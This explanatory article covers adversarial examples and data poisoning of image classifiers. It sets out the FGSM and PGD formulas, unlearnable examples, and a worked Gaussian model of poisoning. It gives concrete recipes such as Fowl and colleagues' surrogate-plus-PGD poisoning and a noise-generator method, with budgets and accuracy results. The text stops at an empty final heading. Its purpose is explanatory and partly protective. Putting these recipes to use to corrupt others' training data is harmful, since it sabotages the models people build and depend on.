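# Adversarial Perturbations and Data Poisoning: Small Invisible Changes and Large Visible Changes to Training Data

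## Attacks on trained models, attacks on training data, and what counts as invisible

Adversarial perturbations and data poisoning are two ways to make a machine-learning model fail by altering the data that goes into it. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a trained model give the wrong output. Data poisoning is a change to training data, made so that a model later trained on it behaves as the person who altered the data wants. Most research on both concerns image classifiers, and the change is usually meant to be too small for people to notice. The change can also be defensive, as when a photographer poisons her own pictures before posting them to make them bad training data for a company that scrapes the web.

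### How a classifier learns, and how developers test it

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as cat, truck and frog. Training requires a collection of images with their correct labels y, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) that measures how wrong the model is on one example. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is near zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

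Training software runs a small batch of images through the model, computes the loss, and then computes the gradient of the loss. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The software then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times.

The developer minimises loss on the training images in order to get low loss on new images from the same source, and estimates the loss on new images using a test set held out of training. Clean test accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Two image collections recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 has a training set of 50,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, and ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adversarial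 Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports 94.6% clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common and fairly small network, compared with the 10% that random guessing would give.

### Altering an input to a finished model

An attacker can use the same gradient method that trains a model to attack it. Training keeps the image fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues discovered this independently in 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input. Security researchers call this kind of attack on a trained model evasion.

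Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the cheapest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

- $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered image.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which do not change.
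- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels: for each pixel value, how fast and which way the loss moves if that value rises.
- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps the direction, +1 or −1, and discards the rate.
- $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the distance each pixel value moves.

An attacker needs only one gradient calculation to alter an image, raising or lowering every pixel value by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. When they changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, one of their neural networks misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Changes of that size are visible, though people can still read the digits easily.

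FGSM trades strength for speed. It was never meant to find the smallest change that works, as Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the original image, so one long step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

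$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

- $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The starting point is the original image, or a random point within the budget around it.
- $\alpha$ is the step size, smaller than $\varepsilon$. Ten steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255 is a typical setting.
- $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ is the projection. Any pixel value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value.

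The remaining symbols have the same meaning as in FGSM. Both formulas push the model's prediction away from the correct label, but not toward any particular wrong label. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead.

To test how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods would not find.

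An attacker without access to the target model can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model instead, because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another, separately trained one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that a decade of new architectures has not removed this weakness.

Tiny changes to an image are enough to make a trained model fail. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports accuracy under a strong battery of attacks, with several limits on how far each pixel value could move. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.7% to 39.2% with a limit of 1/255, to 6.5% with 2/255, and to almost zero with 4/255. A larger network that sorted photographs of birds into 200 species fell from 73.7% to 0.15% with a limit of 1/255, the smallest step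 an ordinary image file can record.

### Altering the data from which a model will learn

Poisoning happens before the model exists, and NIST's taxonomy divides it by purpose. An availability attack lowers accuracy on all ordinary inputs. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs, such as photographs of one person. A backdoor makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square in an image. The model otherwise works normally, so the attacker must control some inputs at the time of use as well as some training data.

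A backdoored model passes an ordinary test on clean images, and so does a model with a handful of targeted errors. An availability attack lowers accuracy on that test, so a developer will notice it as soon as she runs one, and only the changes to the data can be hidden. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) observed in *Unlearnable Examples* that a backdoor is useless to someone who wants to stop others from profiting from her photographs, because the resulting model still works.

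Huang and colleagues coined "unlearnable examples", the usual name for the protective kind of availability attack. An unlearnable example is a correctly labelled training image with a small perturbation that stops models from learning its real content. Huang and colleagues use error-minimizing noise, which lowers the training loss, whereas an adversarial perturbation raises it. Unlearnable data and availability poisoning rely on the same mathematics. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them mainly by intent, since unlearnable data is meant to protect and availability poisoning is meant to sabotage.

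Fowl and colleagues state the goal as an optimization problem with two levels, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(\theta(\delta), x, y\big)\Big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

- $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training images and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their labels, which the poisoner leaves alone.
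- $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $i$, $\delta$ the whole collection of them, and $S$ the set of perturbations within the budget.
- $\theta(\delta)$ stands for the parameters that the victim, the person training on the data, ends up with.
- $D$ is the source of ordinary images, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it.

The right-hand part describes the victim, who trains a model in the usual way by minimizing the loss on the available data. On the left, the poisoner chooses perturbations to maximize the trained model's loss on clean images.

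Finding an adversarial example is easier than poisoning because θ is fixed. In poisoning, every change to δ changes the θ that training produces. To take a single gradient step on the perturbations, the poisoner would have to run the victim's entire training and then trace the effect of each pixel back through all of it. Researchers can solve the inner problem exactly for simple models such as support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, but not for deep networks. Every practical method for deep networks therefore replaces the two-level problem with one that takes less computation, and poisoning methods differ largely in which replacement they use.

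Someone attacking a finished model can adapt to it, but a poisoner has to act before the model is trained. In the setting of Huang and colleagues, she acts only once, when she uploads the picture. She does not know which architecture the victim will choose, how long training will run, or what the victim will do to the images before training.

### Size and fraction are separate budgets

The set S in the formula hides two limits. One is ε, the most that any single example may change. The other is the fraction of examples that may change at all; call it p. With n training images, a poisoner working under both must satisfy

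$$\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{and } \delta_i \neq 0 \ \text{ for at most } pn \text{ of the images.}$$

Classical poisoning has a small p and no real limit on ε. The earliest examples in NIST's account are a 2006 attack on the automatic generation of network worm signatures and a 2008 attack on spam filters. Such attackers slip some samples into a much larger stream of data and can make them as strange as they like, sometimes with wrong labels too. Early availability attacks on support vector machines also altered a small portion of the data. Unlearnable examples have a large p and a small ε. In the standard experiment, every training image is perturbed (p = 1) and ε is 8/255.

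Which case is realistic depends on who holds the data. Fowl and colleagues consider a social media company that alters all its users' pictures before showing them to the public. For a victim who trains only on that site's pictures, p is close to 1. A single user who protects her own album contributes only a tiny share of a scraped collection. Results from the first setting do not carry over to the second, and a figure such as "accuracy fell to 6%" is hard to interpret without both numbers.

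NIST lists control of labels as a further capability and calls poisoning without it "clean-label". Unlearnable examples are clean-label by definition, so a person who checked the pictures against their labels would find nothing wrong.

### Measuring the size of a change

The most common measure of a perturbation's size is the largest change to any single pixel value, called the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An ordinary digital image stores red, green and blue for each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Papers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so a change of 8/255 is eight levels, or about 0.031, which is roughly 3% of the range from darkest to brightest.

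Euclidean length, or $\ell_2$, adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the square root. A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every one of them moves by the full 8/255, the length is

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0314 \times 55.4 \approx 1.74,$$

and no perturbation within the budget can be longer. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, with 150,528 values, the same budget allows a length of about 12.2. A Euclidean figure therefore means nothing without the image size. Some authors count altered pixels instead and let each of them change freely.

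These measures are convenient for gradient methods, but none of them models human vision. Mądry and colleagues used the limit on the largest pixel change as a stand-in for perceived similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to later work. Speckle of eight levels is much easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel, but both count as the same size of change under this limit.

Perceptual scores try to do better. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the internal activations lie, after calibration against human judgements; identical images score 0. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives average scores of both kinds:

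| Budget | SSIM (1 = identical) | LPIPS (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The paper does not describe any of these perturbations as imperceptible, including those at 8/255. This caution is sensible because a low distance score is calculated from a formula, without anyone looking at the images.

An older score, PSNR, puts the average squared change on a logarithmic scale in decibels, with higher values for smaller changes. Two methods with the same budget ε can alter an image by quite different amounts, and PSNR helps show how much of the budget each one uses. With a budget of eight levels, changing every value by the full eight gives 30.1 decibels. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.5 decibels for its protected images at the same budget, which corresponds to a typical change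 of about four levels.

### Whether people see it

Huang and colleagues wrote that previous studies had found noise within 8/255 imperceptible, and they adopted that limit for all their experiments. Fowl and colleagues called the same limit standard practice but described only 4/255 as "almost imperceptible". In 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that a limit of eight levels (8/255) does not guarantee that people will miss the change, and they set their own at four. They supported this with a row of their own example images rather than an experiment. The stricter limit weakened their attack only slightly. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, models trained on their altered images averaged 6.8% clean test accuracy at four levels and 3.8% at eight, compared with 72.8% for models trained on the original images.

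Controlled studies of viewers have produced conflicting results. The largest test of detection comes from the paper with the bird photographs. The study recruited 330 people online, showed them examples of clean and altered pictures, and then had each person judge 50 images at 224 by 224 pixels. Viewers did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. They spotted the alteration more often than not at 4/255, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The conditions favoured detection, because people knew what to look for and each bird appeared in five versions, one of them clean. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that 8/255 is invisible.

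*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that handle both images and text, reports contrary evidence. Viewers in its study also knew that some of the 50 images they saw were altered, but they flagged only 27.4% of the altered ones at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They also made more mistakes on the clean images at the lower budget, so much of their flagging was probably guesswork.

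The type of perturbation may explain much of the gap. In a further test from the same paper, ten people looked at images from four attack methods, all with a budget of 16/255, and picked the half that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and only about 30% from each of two others, a large difference for methods with the same budget. Because every image had been altered, these percentages rank the methods against each other but don't measure how visible any of them is in absolute terms. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) had already argued that attacks commonly claimed to be imperceptible are often visible, particularly when they must work reliably against a network hardened to resist them.

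Other studies asked viewers whether a change was annoying as well as whether they could see it. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) had 36 people compare originals and altered copies side by side and rate each pair 1 for no perceptible difference, 2 for a perceptible but not annoying one, and 3 for an annoying one. Average ratings stayed below 2 for budgets of one to eight levels and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. The average can be below 2 even if many viewers notice the change but don't mind it. That may be good enough for someone posting a holiday picture, but not for a poisoner who hopes to get past a suspicious curator, although the curator, unlike these viewers, has no original to compare.

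People can also see a change and still read the picture correctly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, an early study of handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues (2015) measured a change by the number of pixels altered and did not limit how much each pixel changed. Altering 14.29% of the pixels is plainly visible, but the 349 online participants still named about 90% of the digits correctly when the distortion was at or below that level. Above it, they named 71% correctly.

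Perturbations designed to mislead neural networks can also slightly influence people's judgments. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of one photograph, each altered to push neural networks towards a different wrong label, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Neither version showed a cat, and viewers had unlimited time. With changes of two pixel-value levels out of 255, people chose the version favoured by the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small but statistically reliable. Even with changes of 16 levels, people made few errors when asked directly what a picture showed.

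These experiments all tested perturbations meant for finished models, not unlearnable examples, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoned training data. They best support treating 8/255 as a convention, since a forewarned viewer will often notice a change of that size, depending on the method and the picture. A change of 4/255 is near the limit of what such a viewer can detect, and changes of 1/255 or 2/255 are mostly below it. An attack on a finished model can work at 1/255, but the standard poisoning experiments use 4/255 or 8/255, where invisibility has to be measured rather than assumed.

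The opposite design changes images so heavily that people can no longer recognize what they show, or can no longer identify one attribute, while a model can still perform its intended task on them.

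## A worked example: why the direction of a change matters more than its size

A small statistical model lets us compare the two designs exactly, because one short formula gives every accuracy in it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) used the model to study availability attacks, which it calls delusive attacks. The model was adapted from a similar one that *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used to explain adversarial examples.

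### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of d + 1 numbers called features:

$$x_1 \sim N(y,\,1), \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim N(\eta y,\,1), \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

- $N(m, 1)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1.
- $x_1$ is the strong feature, with mean +1 or −1 depending on the label.
- $x_2$ to $x_{d+1}$ are the weak features, with means of only +0.01 or −0.01.
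- The noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others.

The sign of the strong feature matches the label 84.1% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches it only 50.4% of the time. If there are 40,000 weak features, their average still has a mean of 0.01y, but its standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√40,000 = 0.005. The mean is then two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time. Training for high accuracy therefore favors classifiers that use the weak features.

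The best classifier for such data multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. Write w for the list of weights and m for the list of feature means when y = +1. The total, multiplied by y, follows a bell curve with mean w·m (each weight times its mean, summed) and standard deviation ‖w‖, the Euclidean length of w. The classifier is right whenever that product is positive, so

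$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot m}{\|w\|}\right)$$

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) covers the general case, where the noise can differ between features and be correlated.

With unlimited clean training data, the best weights equal the means, so w = m = (1, η, …, η). Then w·m = 1 + dη², which is 5 for d = 40,000, and ‖w‖ = √5. The accuracy is Φ(√5) = Φ(2.24), or 98.7%.

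### Shifting the weak features against the label

The poisoner now subtracts 0.02y from every weak feature of every training example. She leaves the strong feature and the labels alone. The weak features' means move from 0.01y to −0.01y, so a victim who trains on this data arrives at the weights w = (1, −η, …, −η). Clean test examples still have the original means, which gives

$$w \cdot m = 1 - d\eta^2, \qquad \|w\| = \sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}}\right)$$

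For d = 40,000 this is Φ(−3/√5) = Φ(−1.34), or about 9%. A model that used only the strong feature, which the poisoner never changed, would get 84.1% on the same test. The victim's model gives that feature by far the largest single weight, but it adds only 1 to the average score, while the weak features together subtract 4.

The shift is small. It moves each weak feature by a fiftieth of that feature's noise. Its Euclidean length over all 40,000 features is 0.02 × 200 = 4, compared with about 200 for the noise in a single example.

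Changes of the same size in other directions do much less. Suppose the poisoner moves each weak feature by 0.02 but chooses the direction at random, separately for every feature of every example. The means don't change, the noise rises from 1 to 1.0002, and accuracy remains 98.7%. If she instead chooses at random once per feature, and shifts that feature either toward the label or against it throughout the training set, about half the features have a mean of −0.01y and half have a mean of 0.03y. The victim's accuracy is then about 86%.

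These results would change little with limited data. A victim who set the weights by averaging 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would get roughly 98% accuracy from clean data and 11% from poisoned data.

The poisoner has reversed the relationship between the weak features and y without removing any information about y, so the poisoned data is as easy to classify as the original. A developer who sets aside part of it as a test set will measure 98.7% accuracy, because the weights match the shifted means perfectly. The developer can detect the problem only by testing on clean data.

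Evasion, an attack on a finished model, gives the same formula as poisoning. It reverses the sign of the inputs instead of the weights, which has the same effect on their product. If a model trained on clean data receives test inputs whose weak features have moved by 0.02 against the label, its accuracy is again about 9%. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, prove that this figure is an upper limit when the attacker may also shift the strong feature.

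### Shifting them toward the label

The poisoner could also add 0.02y to every weak feature, which raises the means to 0.03y. The classes are now further apart and the training data is easier to fit. The victim's weights become (1, 3η, …, 3η), and clean accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + 3d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1 + 9d\eta^2}}\right)$$

For d = 40,000 this is Φ(13/√37) = Φ(2.14), or 98.4%, a loss of 0.3 percentage points. The model relies too heavily on the weak features, but every weight still has the correct sign.

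Theorem 2 of Tao and colleagues states the order for any positive η and any number of weak features: training on clean data gives the lowest error on clean tests, strengthening the weak features gives a higher one, and reversing them gives the highest. The formulas give these clean test accuracies:

| Weak features (d) | Clean training data | Shifted toward the label | Shifted against the label |
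|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| 3,300 | 87.6% | 84.1% | 71.9% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| 40,000 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 9.0% |

The harm from strengthening peaks at about 3.5 percentage points, near 3,300 weak features, and then fades. The harm from reversal keeps growing.

Real networks show the same order of harm as the Gaussian model, but in different proportions. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. Perturbations toward a wrong class cut clean test accuracy from 94.6% to 15.7%, and perturbations toward the correct class cut it to 61.4%, a far larger drop than the Gaussian model allows. Tao and colleagues suggest that the helpful patterns appear in every poisoned image but are sparse in clean ones, whereas in the Gaussian model a strengthened feature is still present in clean data at a third of its strength.

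Theorem 3 concerns a victim who uses adversarial training, or training on the worst perturbation of each example within a budget. With a budget of 0.02, the worst perturbation weakens every feature's link to the label by up to 0.02. Reversed weak features have means of size 0.01, so the perturbation can cancel them completely. The best linear classifier therefore gives them zero weight, and its clean accuracy is 84.1% however many there are. Strengthened features have means of 0.03, which the perturbation reduces to 0.01. The weights are then (0.98, 0.01, …, 0.01), almost the same as those from clean data, and accuracy returns to 98.7%. By the theorem, adversarial training gives higher clean accuracy than ordinary training in both cases, for any η below 1/3. The same paper also includes a proven guarantee for arbitrary data.

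The model with 98.7% accuracy is more fragile because it still relies on the weak features. Shifting them by 0.02 at test time brings its accuracy back down to about 9%. The model with 84.1% accuracy ignores the weak features and would lose less than a percentage point even if the attacker moved the strong feature by 0.02. The milder poison can therefore reduce robustness while clean accuracy remains high.

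### Hiding a second label with a large change

Tao and colleagues did not consider changes meant to hide an attribute. The rest of this example is this report's extension of their model, using the same accuracy formula.

Suppose every example has a second label z, also +1 or −1 and independent of y. For portraits, y might indicate whether the person is smiling and z whether she wears glasses. The data has one more coordinate, with mean 2z and noise of standard deviation 1, and no other feature depends on z. A classifier that predicts z from the sign of this coordinate has accuracy Φ(2), or 97.7%.

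The data's owner wants to hide z and keep y predictable. She adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to z's coordinate, a thousand times the poisoner's 0.02. The combined noise has a standard deviation of √(1² + 20²) ≈ 20.02, and accuracy on z falls to Φ(2/20.02) ≈ Φ(0.1), or about 54%. Accuracy on y stays at 98.7% because z's coordinate carries no information about y. The best classifier for y gives that coordinate zero weight, whether the developer trains before or after the owner adds the noise.

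No classifier can predict z from the altered data with better than 54% accuracy. Even someone who knows exactly how the owner made the noise can do no better than take the sign of the coordinate, and retraining on any number of altered examples will not help. Statisticians call the lowest error that any classifier can reach the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how unlearnable data is. The owner's noise raises the Bayes error for z from 2.3% to about 46%, while the poisoner's shift leaves the Bayes error for y at 1.3%.

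For this to work, the owner must release only one noisy copy of each example, because averaging 400 copies, each with fresh noise, would bring accuracy on z back to about 92%. The model for y must also give the noisy coordinate no weight. If imperfect training left a weight of 0.1 there, a tenth of the strong feature's weight, the noise would cut accuracy on y to about 95%.

### Fooling a fixed model without removing anything

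Suppose the owner subtracts 4z from the original coordinate instead of adding noise, which moves its mean from 2z to −2z. A fixed model, trained before the change, still uses the sign of the coordinate as its prediction, so it is right only 2.3% of the time. If the owner tested her protection on that model alone, she would conclude that reversal works far better than noise.

But a model retrained on altered examples with known values of z simply learns the opposite sign.

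| Change to z's coordinate | Accuracy on z, fixed model | Accuracy on z, model retrained on altered data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Add noise of standard deviation 20 | 54% | 54% |
| Subtract 4z | 2.3% | 97.7% |

An accuracy of 2.3% on a two-way question is as informative as 97.7%, because anyone who discovers the error can reverse every answer. The best possible result for hiding z is therefore an accuracy of 50%.

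Reversal fails to conceal z because a model retrained on the altered examples classifies 97.7% of them correctly. It would work as poison, though, because the same model gets only 2.3% of clean examples right. The poisoner did the same thing to y, spreading a shift of the same Euclidean length, 4, over 40,000 weak features. Her attack succeeds if a model trained on her data fails on ordinary data. The owner has to prevent anyone from working out z from the altered data, so the owner needs to test against an opponent who retrains.

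Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a weaker version of this gap in real networks. They trained one network to judge the sentiment of tweets while a second, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the first network's internal representation. The first network was also trained to make the adversary fail. By the end, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same representations, reached 56.0%. Without adversarial training, accuracy had been 64.5%, so the procedure removed some information, but less than the adversary's failure suggested. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a simple classifier trained afterwards recovered attributes that adversarial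 training had apparently suppressed.

It is also harder to hide information in images from classifiers that have been retrained on the altered images. In *Not All Features Are Equal*, Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020) replaced most features of face photographs with constants while trying to keep smiles detectable. Suppressing 95.6% of the features reduced existing classifiers for glasses and black hair almost to chance and lowered smile detection by about five percentage points. Against retrained classifiers, they had to suppress 98.3% of the features, and smile detection fell from its original 91.8% to 78.9%.

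### What the example leaves out

The example gives z its own coordinate, but real attributes often share features. In the face photographs, the features useful for detecting smiles overlapped more with those for glasses than with those for hair. At the same level of suppression, a retrained classifier lost less accuracy on glasses than on hair.

The kept and hidden attributes can also be correlated. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) proves that if the kept attribute is more common in one group than in the other, no method can both predict it perfectly and fully conceal the group. In the Gaussian model, if z equals y 90% of the time, then even after the owner deletes z's coordinate, anyone who predicts y with 98.7% accuracy can guess z correctly 89% of the time by using that prediction as the guess for z.

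In this example, the poisoner and the owner both know in advance which coordinates matter, but with photographs they would not. A poisoner can estimate the directions from a surrogate model, which is easy in the linear case. One FGSM step of 0.02 against a classifier trained on clean data produces the shift against the label. The step also moves the strong feature by 0.02, which makes almost no difference. Tsipras and colleagues point out that separately trained classifiers will rely on the same weak features, so the directions transfer from one classifier to another.

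The owner's search is harder than the poisoner's because a single overlooked feature may reveal z, while a poisoner can miss some weak features and still do damage. *Obfuscation via Information Density Estimation* (2019) proposes measuring which features leak the sensitive attribute and obscuring only those. In deep networks, the owner has to experiment to find directions that can take heavy noise without harming the main task.

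The largest omission from this example is deep networks, which learn their own features instead of weighting a given list. Zhu, Miao and colleagues found in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images still reached over 30% clean test accuracy, while deep networks fell as low as 10%, the same as guessing. They attribute this to successive layers amplifying a small change to the pixels.

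Research on backdoors also suggests that linear calculations understate the danger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a simple model that learns a feature. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the same success against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the model that learns a feature.

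The example also assumes that all the original features are equally noisy. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analysed backdoors in Gaussian data where the noise varies by direction. A trigger of fixed size did the most damage along the direction in which the data varied least. Strengthening the training trigger helped the attacker only up to a point, after which the attack's success rate fell while accuracy on clean data kept rising. The paper reports the same effects in ResNet-18.

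## Using ordinary adversarial examples as training data

A poisoner working with photographs has to find which features to shift without tracing each pixel's effect through the victim's entire training. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) did this by training one network to poison another.

### A network that generates the noise

Their noise generator resembles an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short internal code and expands the code back to full size. It takes an image and returns a perturbation, and its last layer keeps every value within ε. The second network is an imaginary victim, an ordinary classifier. In each of 500 rounds, the victim starts from random parameters and trains on images carrying the generator's current noise, while the software records every step. The software then replays the record and makes two calculations at each step:

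$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta,\ x + g_\xi(x),\ y\big), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \beta\,\nabla_\xi L\big(\theta',\ x,\ y\big)$$

- $g_\xi$ is the generator and $\xi$ its parameters.
- $\theta$ holds the victim's recorded parameters, and $\theta'$ its parameters after one more step on noisy images.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes.

The first calculation is a training step on poisoned images. The second changes the generator so that this step would have left the victim with a higher loss on clean images. The method therefore looks ahead one training step instead of through the whole of training. The recording matters because the two networks did not converge when Feng and colleagues updated them in turn without it.

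On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, a small network's clean test accuracy fell from 77.3% to 28.8%. On handwritten digits, with a much larger budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.25%. On a two-way task of distinguishing bulbuls, a type of songbird, from jellyfish, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although results varied widely between runs.

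Feng and colleagues then tested the trained victim models on the noise alone. On noise generated for test images, the CIFAR-10 victim predicted the correct label 73% of the time, so it had learned to classify the perturbations themselves. They also trained a linear classifier on the poisoned digits and found that its weights pointed the opposite way from those learned on clean digits, much as in the Gaussian example.

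### Attacking a frozen model instead

Fowl and colleagues put the cost of training such a generator at five to seven days on a graphics processor, even for simple datasets. Their own method, from 2021, needs no generator and no simulated victim. On CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model, by default a ResNet-18, on the clean images for 40 epochs (passes through the data), then freeze its parameters.
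2. Run 250 steps of PGD on every training image, within a budget of 8/255. Random flips and crops during this stage help the perturbation survive the same alterations in the victim's training.
3. Leave each image's correct label in place and release the set.

The victim then trains a new network from scratch, for 100 epochs in their tests. The poisoner can choose between two objectives, one untargeted and one class-targeted:

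$$\text{untargeted:}\ \ \max_{\delta \in S} \sum_{i} L(\theta^*, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \qquad\quad \text{class-targeted:}\ \ \min_{\delta \in S} \sum_{i} L\big(\theta^*, x_i + \delta_i, \pi(y_i)\big)$$

Here θ* is the frozen surrogate, and π assigns every class a different class as its target. Fowl and colleagues used the class three places further along the list, so the target for aeroplanes was cats and the target for cats was frogs. In the untargeted version, the surrogate's gradient determines the wrong class.

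The victim's parameters appear in neither formula. With θ* fixed, each sum splits into a separate problem for every image, and each of those is an ordinary adversarial attack. A social media company could therefore alter pictures as they arrive, whereas the method of Huang and colleagues, as Fowl and colleagues describe it, needs the whole training set at once. But the objective gives no guarantee that training on the result will go badly. That had to come from experiments, and these are the clean test accuracies for ResNet-18 victims:

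| Perturbation of the training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.52% | not reported |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Random noise of the same maximum size has almost no effect, as in the Gaussian example. The attack also works on architectures that the poisoner did not use to make the poison. The untargeted CIFAR-10 poison at 8/255 reduced accuracy to between 6% and 11% across five victim architectures.

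The untargeted version does much worse on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues suspect that it pushes images from many classes into a few, so that the added patterns no longer help a network tell the classes apart and the network ignores them. The effectiveness of untargeted poison also varies with its random starting point, and the figures in the table come from one of the better sets. The researchers recommend the class-targeted version because it is more stable.

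The choice of surrogate matters less than one might expect, except that the attack barely works when the surrogate is adversarially trained. Poisons made with four architectures other than ResNet-18 reduced a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy to between 9.7% and 18.5%, while a poison made with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 left it at 81.8%.

The poisoner also needs clean data to train the surrogate, and must control nearly all the victim's data, because a model trained on data with even a modest clean share does about as well as one trained on that share alone. If the victim uses adversarial training, accuracy returns to 83%.

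### What the victim learns

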